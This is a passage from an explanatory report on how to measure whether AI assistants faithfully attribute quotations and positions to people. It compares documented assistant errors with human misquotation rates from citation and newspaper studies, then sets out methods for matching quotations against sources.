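# Measuring whether language models faithfully represent a person's actual positions

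## Positions, attributions and the ways they go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. People use them to find out what other people think, such as what a senator said about a bill, what a colleague argued in a long email thread, or whether an economist still holds a view she published ten years ago. The answer is usually an *attribution*, a statement that a named person said, wrote or believes something. Attributions can go wrong in ways that ordinary factual sentences cannot. The model may invent the words or attribute someone else's words to the person, or the person may have since given up the view.

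### Where the answer comes from

A model can produce its answer in four settings, and the setting decides what evidence there is to check the answer against.

The user may supply a text, such as an interview transcript, and ask for the speaker's view. A reader can then check the answer against the transcript. Or the model may search for a text, on the web or in a company's files, in which case it can choose the wrong document or misread the right one. Without either, the model answers from memory, that is, from whatever traces of the person's words training left in its numerical parameters, and the reader has to find a document to check the answer against. Lastly, the model may predict the person's view by extrapolating from information about them and people like them. For example, it may be asked what a novelist who died in 1950 would have thought of social media, or how a particular customer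 would answer a survey question that nobody has put to her. Nobody can look up the right answer, because the person never gave one.

Test designers measure these abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Among these, Grounding tests answers based on a supplied document, Search tests answers based on retrieved pages, and Parametric tests answers from memory. The leaderboard averages the scores for convenience, but its designers advise reading each score separately because each task measures a different aspect of factuality. None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model predicts a person's views.

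Everyday assistants mix these settings, and the reader often cannot tell which one produced a given sentence. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of assistants' errors from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes an example. In May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, although the source it cited had the correct information about his successor, Leo XIV. Most likely, the answer came from memory and only the citation came from the search.

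### Reporting a belief without vouching for it

An attribution reports a *position*, which is what a person holds on a question at a given time, with the strength and conditions they attach to it. "She would accept a wealth tax if other countries adopted one" and "She wants a wealth tax" express different positions. The main evidence for a position is *the record*, the person's own documented words (texts, transcripts, recordings, votes and questionnaire answers).

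An attribution can be accurate even when the belief it reports is false. Philosophers call sentences such as "Lois believes that Clark Kent is not strong" propositional attitude reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* discusses them using the case of Lois Lane, who works with Clark Kent without knowing that he is Superman. The sentence about Lois is true, although Clark Kent is in fact very strong. Correcting it to say that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong would misreport her belief.

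Language models sometimes make that correction. James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on their paper. The newer models (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later ones) were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that…". When the sentence began "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for older models. Attributions are normally in the third person, and in that form the weakness had already become small in newer models on short test sentences.

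Models seem to make this mistake because they often answer whether a belief is true when asked whether the person holds it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even if X is false. When X was false, the models answered yes 48.3% of the time, averaged over four ordinary ways of expressing belief. Telling them not to fact-check raised the figure to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently report the person's belief more often than they did without instructions.

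A summary or paraphrase is *faithful* if it agrees with its source text, and a statement is *factual* if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an article about a London mayoral election. One system's summary added that the election was in 2016. The year was right, but the article did not give it, so the detail was factual but unfaithful. Paraphrases, and anything a reader could infer from the article, did not count as errors.

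Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could add true information from outside the article if this made the summary better, though they acknowledged that researchers did not agree on the point. In the systems they tested, which have long since been replaced, over 90% of the material added from outside the article was wrong. This tolerance is hard to defend for attributions. Suppose a mayor says that a bridge will open in spring, and a summary reports her as saying that it will open in spring at a cost of 40 million. Even if the cost is correct, the attribution is wrong because she never mentioned it.

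With longer documents, models can fail in the opposite way, by removing or changing what the source does contain. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models have learned in one document and contradicted it in the other. When asked simply to summarise, all 22 model versions tested were less faithful to the documents that contradicted it, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by stronger ones, dropped from about 99% to 66.7%. Across the models, some of the failed summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims" or inserted a word like "debunked", while others stated the reverse of the source without warning.

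These documents described large studies and were written for the experiment. The gap nearly vanished for political, moral and historical claims that models do not confidently treat as true or false. The finding therefore matters most for people whose positions contradict what a model has learned as fact. This mechanism is less likely to distort the view of someone who opposes a tax than that of someone who thinks a vaccine is dangerous, and a doctor or historian, for example, needs an accurate report of the second view just as much.

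### Words and content

Attributions also differ in how closely they are meant to follow the original wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* illustrates this with a remark by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A *direct quotation* presents words, normally in quotation marks, as exactly what the person said, as in: Quine said, "Quotation has a certain anomalous feature." Writing that Quine said quotation has a certain anomalous feature reports the content without implying that those were his exact words. Such a report can also be a *paraphrase*, which restates what a person said in other words, for instance that Quine found something odd about quotation.

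Replacing "anomalous" with "odd" makes the direct quotation false but leaves the indirect report true. More generally, the Encyclopedia notes that synonyms are not interchangeable inside quotation marks. For example, "bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" does not. Newspapers often mix the two forms, as in 'Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature".' In a mixed report, the quoted words must be exact and the whole sentence must give the content correctly, which it can fail to do even when every quoted word is genuine. EBU holds direct quotations to a stricter standard than paraphrases partly because attributing exact words to someone can carry legal liability.

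### One text, the whole record, or the person's own verdict

A checker can compare an attribution with a single text, everything the person has put on record, or what the person says when asked. The results may conflict, as they did for Barack Obama's position on same-sex marriage.

In 1996, as a state senate candidate, Obama wrote in a questionnaire, "I favor legalizing same-sex marriages." In 2008, running for president, he told a church audience, "I believe that marriage is the union between a man and a woman." In office he described himself as "evolving", and in May 2012 he announced his support for same-sex marriage. *Axelrod* (Miller, 2015), a Time news story, set out this history when Obama's former strategist David Axelrod published a memoir. Axelrod wrote that Obama already supported same-sex marriage during the 2008 campaign and had concealed it on political advice. Obama disputed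 this in a BuzzFeed News interview that the Associated Press reported. He said Axelrod was "mixing up my personal feelings with my position on the issue", and that it was not quite accurate that he had always been in favour of marriage as such.

If a model has only Obama's 2008 remarks, "Obama opposes same-sex marriage" is the faithful answer. Checking an answer against one text takes little effort, and two checkers will mostly agree, which makes this method attractive for measurement. But the opposite answer would be just as faithful to the 1996 questionnaire, and neither document contains any hint of the reversal that followed.

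The whole record puts the statements in date order, so an apparent contradiction becomes a series of changes. It takes more work, because someone has to assemble it and decide, for example, whether a vote outweighs an interview. For a private person, it may amount to a few posts. It also doesn't show whether the person was sincere. People ordinarily infer beliefs from words by a principle the philosopher Saul Kripke called disquotation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes, at that time, what the sentence expresses. The formulation includes "at that time" because people can change their minds. Axelrod's charge was that the sincerity was missing in 2008, and no comparison with the transcript could have revealed that.

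Asking the person can reveal things no document records, such as what they meant, which conditions they left unspoken and whether they still hold the position. But in 2015 Obama was describing himself as he had been seven years earlier, and he had a reputation to protect. He explained his 1996 answer as a sign that he had been "struggling with what was a real issue", which is hard to reconcile with the answer's unequivocal wording. A person's own verdict is strong evidence of what they think now, but weaker evidence of what they thought in the past. It may be the only evidence available when the attribution is a prediction, and it can't be obtained if the person has died.

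The evidence needed to support an attribution depends on its wording. One transcript is enough for "In 2008 Obama said that marriage was between a man and a woman." Supporting "Obama has publicly supported same-sex marriage since 2012" takes a good part of the record. Axelrod's account conflicts with Obama's own on the claim that "Obama privately supported same-sex marriage in 2008," and an answer that states it as fact goes beyond what anyone outside that circle can know.

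### Kinds of distortion

The EBU's toolkit grew out of a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all since replaced. The toolkit sorts the errors into "failure modes", nine of which directly concern attributions.

One case, with invented people and an invented newspaper, can illustrate all nine. In March 2024 a councillor, Maria Lindqvist, tells the *Harbour Gazette*: "I think a charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air, and I would vote for one once the night buses are running." In the same article a shopkeeper, Tom Adeyemi, says a charge would drive his customers away. A year later Lindqvist tells the paper she has changed her mind and will vote against any charge. Each version below misreports the 2024 article, except the outdated statement, which answers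 a question asked in 2026.

| Kind of distortion | Distorted version (invented) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Lindqvist said: "Drivers have had their own way for too long." | She said nothing of the kind. |
| Altered quotation | Lindqvist said: "A charge on cars in the old town will clean up the air." | "I think" has gone, and "would" has become "will". |
| Wrong speaker | "I would vote for one once the night buses are running," said Adeyemi. | The words are real, but they are Lindqvist's. |
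| Unmarked quotation | Lindqvist thinks a charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air. | Her own wording appears without quotation marks, as if it were a paraphrase. |
| Misattributed opinion | The *Harbour Gazette* argues that charging drivers would improve the air. | The paper reported this view and did not endorse it. |
| Opinion given as fact | Charging drivers would improve the air in the old town. | Nothing shows that this is one councillor's opinion. |
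| Wrong scope | Lindqvist would back a charge across the whole city once the night buses run. | She spoke only of the old town. |
| Outdated statement | Lindqvist supports a charge, provided the night buses run first. | This was her position in 2024; she reversed it in 2025. |
| Omitted viewpoint | Asked for the views in the article: Lindqvist expects cleaner air and would vote for a charge once the night buses run. | Every word is right, and Adeyemi's objection is missing. |

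Fabrication and alteration differ by degree. EBU calls a quotation altered when somebody did say something, but not in those words, and a small change can be enough to replace the point. Perplexity quoted a sentence about Türkiye as ending "EU membership criteria remain unmet", when the European Parliament had written that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The change turned the Parliament's refusal to negotiate into a statement about how far Türkiye has got. An unmarked quotation may leave the speaker's position intact, but the reader can't tell whose words these are, and a journalist at the American broadcaster NPR remarked that the practice can amount to plagiarism.

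News organisations are especially exposed to misattributed opinion because their articles are full of other people's views. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, though the criticism was not SVT's. The error is harder to catch when the answer names no one, because a checker who looks for names and verifies the views attributed to them will miss it. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of answers drawn from documents, found that a senator's opinion at a hearing had similarly become an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Some of the answers hedged with phrases such as "is seen as" but did not identify who held the view.

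Checking sentence by sentence also misses omitted viewpoints, since each sentence may be accurate. Copilot once used an article about a Czech radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them. An outdated statement can also be faithful to its source, so only a search for later pages will reveal that it is outdated.

The categories overlap, as EBU acknowledges. The altered quotation in the table, for example, also overstates Lindqvist's certainty. Other errors are hard to classify. "Lindqvist would vote for a charge" drops her condition about the buses, which one evaluator might label lack of fidelity to the source and another omission of a material detail. Because a single sentence can fall under several categories, adding the category totals does not give the number of faulty answers.

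### Counting the errors

An error rate means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, and 40 of them contain a total of 80 direct quotations. Eight of the quotations, spread across 5 answers, are wrong. The error rate is 5% if measured over all answers (5 of 100), 12.5% over answers with quotations (5 of 40), and 10% over quotations (8 of 80).

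All three figures are correct. The 5% is how often an answer will contain a misquotation. The 10% is the relevant figure for someone about to copy one quotation into an article, and the 12.5% is the relevant figure for an editor deciding whether to check an answer that contains quotations. An assistant can also improve the 5% figure by quoting less. If quotations appeared in 20 answers instead of 40, and the same proportion of those answers contained an error, the rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% of all answers without any gain in accuracy.

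The difference matters when reading published results. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, found significant problems with direct quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained one, or just under 5% of all 2,709 answers. The threshold also matters, because the journalists could rate an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, and a figure that includes "some" will be higher than one that counts only significant issues.

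Every such figure depends on someone's judgement that an attribution was wrong, and raters differ. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree on about 82% of them but have a kappa of about 0.

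Researchers also use kappa to test an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Nguyen and Salim labelled 200 samples of model reasoning by hand and found a kappa of 0.78 between their labels and their judge's. Zahraei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.952 for deciding whether a summary was faithful and 0.869 for deciding which of eight behaviours it showed. High agreement means the raters apply the same standard, but that standard may still be the wrong one for the question. For example, two raters who had read only the 2024 article would agree perfectly that Maria Lindqvist supports the charge.

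## How often people misreport each other

A language model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Two bodies of research, both begun decades before these models existed, provide one. In the first, specialists check whether the works cited in scientific articles support the articles' claims. In the second, researchers send news stories to the people named in them and ask those people to point out errors. A few linguists have also compared printed quotations with recordings.

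### Checking citations against the cited work

In research on citation, a *quotation error* is a claim that misreports the content of the work it cites, with or without quotation marks. Most are paraphrases. The studies exclude misspelt names and wrong page numbers.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations or references in the medical literature. They estimate that 16.9% were incorrect, and that 8.0% of quotations contained major errors and 7.8% minor ones. The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. Only 36 of the studies reported major and minor errors, so the parts don't add up exactly to the total.

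The studies' definitions of major and minor errors differ only slightly. An error is major if the cited work contradicts the claim, fails to support it or has nothing to do with it. In an early study, published in 1985, De Lacey and colleagues found an article stating that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the works it cited did not mention the syndrome. A minor error gets something wrong without destroying the meaning. For example, one article mentioned "42 patients" when the original had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

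Some errors classed as minor still seriously misreport what the original researchers concluded. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives the example of an article reporting no association between vitamin A levels in the blood and later cancer. The cited study had found no association with breast cancer and made no claim about other cancers. Mogull counts this as a minor error, along with other generalisations and oversimplifications. The 8.0% figure for major errors therefore leaves out some distortions that matter a good deal for judging whether a person's position is reported faithfully.

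Raters also agree less about minor errors, so the rate of major errors is the more reliable figure. Seven of the 46 studies reported Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.73, a good level of agreement. But an earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), found one study that had calculated kappa separately for minor errors, and it was only 0.26.

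Both figures vary between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate from 5% to 46%. Articles in more prestigious journals had slightly lower error rates, but prestige explained little of the variation. The rate has stayed flat since research began in the 1980s, despite repeated advice to authors to read what they cite.

Error rates look similar in other fields. Jergas and Baethge describe a check of 306 references in ecology, in which 7.2% did not support the claim and another 11.1% were ambiguous. For psychology, the Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* reports an estimate by Cobb and colleagues (2024) that one citation in ten completely mischaracterises the cited study's findings. That is close to the rate of major errors in medicine.

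Some authors have probably never read the work they cite. Jergas and Baethge mention an analysis in physics that traced how misprints spread between reference lists, and estimated from this that authors had copied 70–90% of citations from other papers. Authors who have read the work may misremember it. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) suggests that even careful authors remember the gist of a paper but forget its details, or confuse one paper with another. Its review of more than 1,400 papers puts the miscitation rate at 44.8%, so far above the medical figure that the two reviews probably counted different things.

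### Why the medical reviews disagree

Three reviews of the medical literature, drawing on many of the same studies, arrive at quite different totals.

| Review | Studies | Total error rate | Share of what | Secondary quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | Mostly references | Included where the original study counted them |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | 14.5% | Quotations, partly estimated | Excluded where possible |
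| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | Quotations, partly estimated | Included where the original study counted them |

The first and last rows use different denominators, so the lower rate in the last row doesn't show that medical authors became more careful. An article lists each reference once but may quote it several times, and any of those quotations can be wrong. Most of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, which inflates the result. In one orthopaedics study, 136 errors came to 68% of the 200 references but 34.2% of the 398 quotations.

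Mogull recalculated the error rate across all 15 studies per quotation instead of per reference. The studies had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 24.1%. Where a study had not reported how many quotations it checked, he estimated 1.66 per reference, the average from four studies that had. That gave 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5%. Baethge and Jergas later applied a similar correction to the 28 studies from their own 2015 review, and the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly their new figure.

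The correction may go too far. Suppose an article cites 100 references 166 times. If checkers examine all 166 citations and find 24 errors, the rate is 14.5%. If they examine one citation per reference and find 24 errors, the rate is 24%, and dividing by 166 would understate it. It is often unclear which method a published study used. In the 2025 review, the 22 studies with an estimated denominator had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the other 24. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests using estimated denominators understates the error rate. Baethge and Jergas think their total is more likely too low than too high. Mogull thinks his may be slightly too high, because several studies recorded only the most serious error for each reference. One in six is a fair summary of the medical evidence, but a true rate of one in five would not be surprising.

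Some later accounts of these findings are inaccurate or out of date. In a 2025 speech reproduced in Schneider's *QOTD* (2025), Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said that "17% of citations in the general literature" misrepresent the findings of the cited paper. The study behind that figure covered only medicine, and its 17% includes minor errors and secondary quotations. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, researchers who audited invented references in 2026 still used the older figure, writing that about one in four references in medical articles contains errors.

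### Asking the people in the story

Citation studies compare one text with another, but newspaper researchers have mostly asked the people being reported on. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in the stories, asking what was inaccurate. The data journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of results from this survey and seven later ones. Charnley's results cover 591 stories, 46% of which had at least one error. The later surveys found errors in 41% to 61% of stories.

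The largest of these studies is Scott Maier's, published in 2005 and, according to the American Journalism Review, conducted in 2002 and 2003. Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to a main source for each, with a questionnaire listing types of error, and 68% replied. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that sources said they had been misquoted in 21.0% of the stories, which made misquotation the most common factual error. In 21.3% of the stories, sources said quotations were distorted, meaning technically correct but misleading or out of context. A story can be in both groups, so the percentages should not be added. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), sources rated the misquotations 3.0 on average.

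Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey with five Swiss newspapers in 2008. People complained of misquotation in 26.5% of the stories and of distortion in 28.0%, though they considered the errors less serious than the Americans had. In Italy only 15% of those approached replied, so the results there are no more than a rough indication.

The people who did not answer could change these figures considerably, because someone with a grievance has more reason to fill in a six-page questionnaire. If none of the people who did not answer had been misquoted, the American rate would fall from 21.0% to about 14% of all the stories sent out, and the Swiss rate to about 13%. These lower limits rest on an extreme assumption and are still substantial, though they are shares of stories rather than of quotations.

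### The person as judge

These surveys rely on people to know what they said and to report it fairly. Tillinghast (1982) tested this in *Newspaper Errors*. He surveyed people named in stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, in the summer of 1980, received answers on 270 stories, and showed the complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories. The reporters disputed 78% of the alleged errors. They accepted almost half of the complaints about plain facts such as names and numbers, but rejected 95% of those that Tillinghast classed as matters of judgement, including misquotations, omissions and misplaced emphasis.

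Reporters have reputations to protect too, so the share of those complaints that were baseless may be lower than 95%. Reporters over 35 accepted 40% of all complaints, while younger ones accepted 14%. Tillinghast took this difference as a sign that reporters had made more errors than they were willing or able to admit.

A companion paper, *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982), describes individual disputes that show more clearly how people judge reports about themselves. In one, a judge had lifted a city's ban on certain fireworks. The judge conceded that the article was accurate and the quotations correct, but objected that it made the ruling look insensitive to the danger of fire. Letters, telephone calls and face-to-face confrontations had followed. The objection concerned the judge's public image at least as much as the judge's words, but it had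 some merit, because the ruling had dealt only with the legal issues before the court and the article had not made that clear.

In another case, the two sides remembered differently what was said. A man promoting gold prospecting insisted he had said that $30 worth of gold was the least a person could find in a day, but the article had called it the average. The reporter checked his notes and found that the man had used the word "average" quite a few times. Notes are better evidence than memory, but only a recording could have settled the matter.

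People who say they were misreported can also be right when the reporter sees no problem. The adviser to a college newspaper complained about an article that said the staff had not yet decided whether to print liquor and tobacco advertisements. The adviser said the staff had been discussing beer and wine and had no plans to advertise liquor or tobacco. The reporter replied that it was all "in the same alcoholic bag". If the adviser is right, the article presented the staff as undecided on a question they had already settled. A checker who did not know what the staff had discussed might well have let the sentence pass.

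People can be lenient about errors as well as touchy. In a 2009 Irish survey that Porlezza and colleagues describe, only 3.4% of 134 respondents rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. The same researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29. An earlier American study found that people were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Few errors lead to a published correction. Slate reports that in a later study by Maier, people identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, of which the newspapers corrected 23. The number of corrections or complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often a person or an AI system misreports people.

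People may also reject an accurate report because they have since changed their minds. These surveys mostly avoid this problem by asking about recent stories, but it is more serious when a model reports something a person wrote ten years ago. The fictional councillor Maria Lindqvist, for example, reversed her position on the car charge in 2025. If she read a summary of her 2024 interview today, she might reject it because she no longer agrees with it. A questionnaire can reduce the problem by asking separately whether the summary reports what she said then and whether it reports what she thinks now. It should also show her the original text before she answers the first question.

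### Printed quotations against recordings

Recordings leave little room for dispute about what someone said. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared newspaper quotations with tapes, and the Deseret News described her findings in 1991. In national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates, 40% of the quotations were not word for word. For Arizona newspaper reporters and professional writers at her university, the figure was 90%.

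Most of the changes were trivial. One speaker said "greenery" and the newspaper printed "landscaping". A candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" and was quoted as stating that this was the real question. Some changes altered the content, as when "Spanish" became "Mexican". Lehrer found no sign of deliberate misquotation and blamed memory. She explained that people can usually hold the exact words of about one clause, then keep its meaning and discard the wording to make room for the next.

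Journalists also change words on purpose. Haapanen (2017), in *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism*, compared recordings of Finnish press interviews with the published articles and then asked the journalists about their choices. The changes ranged from small revisions to substantial alterations of meaning, and the journalists followed the needs of the article more than any rule about exact wording. They often removed their own part in the conversation. If a reporter asks, "Were you disappointed with the ruling?" and the interviewee answers, "Yes, very", the article might quote the interviewee as saying, "I was very disappointed with the ruling".

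Professional rules disagree on whether journalists may alter quotations. The Associated Press stylebook that Haapanen cites forbids changing a quotation even to correct minor grammatical errors, while other handbooks permit tidying that preserves the meaning. Nine in ten of the Arizona quotations broke the stricter rule, but most were acceptable under the looser one. People tend not to notice, or not to mind, a changed word that leaves their point intact, which helps explain the gap between Lehrer's rates and the 21% of stories in which Maier's respondents reported misquotation.

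### What a fair comparison with AI would need

These figures can't be meaningfully compared with the results for AI assistants. In the EBU study of mid-2025 assistants, 12% of the answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them, while Maier's newspapers misquoted people in 21% of stories. But the EBU figure counts only problems that journalists judged significant, whereas Maier's includes every misquotation, however slight, reported by the people quoted.

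Reporters were also mostly turning speech into print under a deadline, often from notes, whereas an assistant that quotes a web page only has to copy the text in front of it. The right comparison for that assistant is a person copying from the same page, who ought to make very few mistakes. Lehrer's reporters would be a fairer comparison for a model that quotes from memory, though they had heard the speaker themselves, usually not long before.

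A proper test would give people and models the same transcripts, instructions and length limit. Its write-up should state whether the people were professional reporters or ordinary readers, how much time they had, and whether they could use notes or search. Published articles have usually been edited, so either both sets of answers should be edited or neither. Two raters, unaware of who or what had written each answer, would compare it with the transcript and record minor and major errors separately. They would also record overgeneralisations as a separate category. The interviewees could then judge the same answers without knowing their origin, which would show how far their judgments differ from ratings based on the transcript. Authors could do the same for summaries of their own papers.

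The results should give errors per attribution as well as per answer, along with the number of attributions each side made. To distinguish a major error rate of 8% from one of 4%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs roughly 550 independent attributions from each side. Attributions from the same transcript are not independent, so a study that takes several from each transcript would need more.

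A human baseline for such a test has also become harder to obtain. Baethge and Jergas pooled studies of quotations published up to 2022, and they suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI. Authors and reporters now use language models to search, summarise and draft, so an error in a recent article may have started in a model's summary. Researchers who want a human baseline today will have to collect it under supervision or take it from texts written before these models came into use.

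## Direct quotations: whether the person said those words

A direct quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase because a program can compare the quotation with the source word for word, without interpreting what the speaker meant. People still have to decide how close a match must be and what to conclude when the program finds none.

### Matching a quotation to the record

In the EBU study of mid-2025 assistants, Canada's French-language public broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT replied that Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, had called the American measures a "stupid trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist could find no source for the quotation. According to the journalist, Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do."

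A checking program first extracts the quotation and the speaker and source given in the answer. It has to recognise French and German quotation marks as well as English ones, and skip the marks around titles. In this example, it extracts "stupid trade war", attributed to Trudeau. This step misses words borrowed without quotation marks.

Next the program normalises both texts by removing differences that don't affect the wording. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, describes a typical procedure. Its program puts everything in lower case, converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones, reduces runs of spaces to a single space, strips out list bullets and reference markers, and then looks for the quotation in the source. There is no exact match for "stupid trade war" in "it's a very stupid thing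 to do".

The program can then look for a near match. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In the three-word Trudeau quotation, "stupid" matches but "trade" and "war" do not, so the distance is 2 words. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a distance of up to 15% of the quotation's length, and no more than 10 words or word-like units. Since 15% of three words is less than one word, the Trudeau quotation would have to match exactly, so it fails this test.

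Other programs use different matching rules. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles experts' public statements for use by AI agents, requires a similarity of 0.82 but automatically accepts anything under 20 characters, because short strings are hard to match reliably. "Stupid trade war" has 16 characters, so it would pass without any comparison. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which checks quotations from research papers, requires 0.6 on its own score. A published figure for "verified quotations" therefore means little without the matching rule, particularly in news, where many quotations are only a few words long.

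Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. The fictional councillor Maria Lindqvist said, "I think a charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air." The altered version, "A charge on cars in the old town will clean up the air", differs from the matching part of her sentence by one word in 13, or 8%, so it passes the 15% rule even though her doubt has disappeared. In a real case, Sharon Graham, the head of the British trade union Unite, said that the union's members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". This preserves most of the meaning, but Perplexity's 14-word sentence is nine edits away from hers, so it fails the 15% rule. It should fail, because quotation marks indicate a speaker's exact words. It is best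 to have a person check near matches, because accepting them automatically would let through the small changes that matter most, such as the loss of Lindqvist's doubt.

If the cited source contains no match, the last step is to search everything else the person has said. Radio-Canada's journalist did this for Trudeau and found that several news outlets had quoted his real words and also written that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. The journalist thought this was probably the source of ChatGPT's mistake. ChatGPT had apparently put the reporters' summary in quotation marks, which makes it an altered quotation, or arguably a fabricated one, since only "stupid" among its three words is Trudeau's. The same sentence would have been a fair paraphrase without the quotation marks.

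### Where matching breaks down

Translation further complicates the Trudeau example, because ChatGPT had answered Radio-Canada in French and EBU printed the exchange in English. English-language news reports from March 2025 quote Trudeau as saying "this is a very dumb thing to do". The "very stupid thing" in EBU's report is probably a translation of a French version of his remark. It differs from the English reports by two words in seven, so it would fail the 15% rule that "stupid trade war" failed.

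Translation can reverse a quotation's meaning. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment in which a presenter had joked that the gesture was "très explicite" and no "coucou nazi". *Coucou* is a casual "hi", so the joke is that this was no friendly wave. EBU's report translates Gemini's version as both "it's not a Nazi hello" and "it's not a Nazi salute". The second translation reads as a denial that Musk had saluted. A checker should compare quotations in the language the person spoke and ask for translations to be labeled, because string comparison can't determine whether a translation is fair.

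The check can also miss misleading splices. Because writers legitimately shorten quotations with an ellipsis, *Verifiable by Construction* accepts a quotation if its fragments all occur in the source in the same order. The program ignores fragments of fewer than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. Under that rule, Lindqvist could be quoted as saying, "A charge on cars in the old town would clean up the air … once the night buses are running." Both fragments are hers and in the right order, but the splice makes the cleaner air depend on the buses, when she had said that her vote did. A stricter program could flag any ellipsis that joins parts of different clauses, though a person would still have to read the passage.

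Even an unbroken, exact quotation can mislead without its context. "I would vote for one" matches Lindqvist's words exactly but omits her condition. Gemini misled in a different way by presenting the Radio France joke, which came from a satirical segment, as evidence in a serious answer. *mimeo* notes that a match shows only that the wording is in the stored record.

The record may be incomplete or inconsistent. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which matches quotations to moments in recordings of the US Congress, uses two versions of each speech, the official Congressional Record and an automatic transcript of the audio. The two differ, so a quotation can match one but not the other. For most people, no official record exists. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence against a quotation attributed to a judge's published opinion, but weak evidence against a remark supposedly made at an unrecorded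 conference talk. Finding the same words on ten websites adds little confidence, because all ten may have copied one article.

### How accurately models copy

Models make copying mistakes even when the passage is in the prompt. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages exactly from documents they were given. The best model they tested without extra training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded 82% of the time on average. It copied 99% of random character strings correctly, but only 77% of passages from scientific articles and 56% of contract clauses.

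The model's 44% failure rate on contracts doesn't measure how often it misquotes, because the task also required finding the right clause and putting it in a set format. The model copies random strings almost perfectly, so it can reproduce characters, and most of its failures on ordinary prose probably came from starting or stopping in the wrong place. A quotation that stops early fails this test even if all its words are genuine. One of the smaller models, for example, gave only the first sentence of a two-sentence laboratory procedure.

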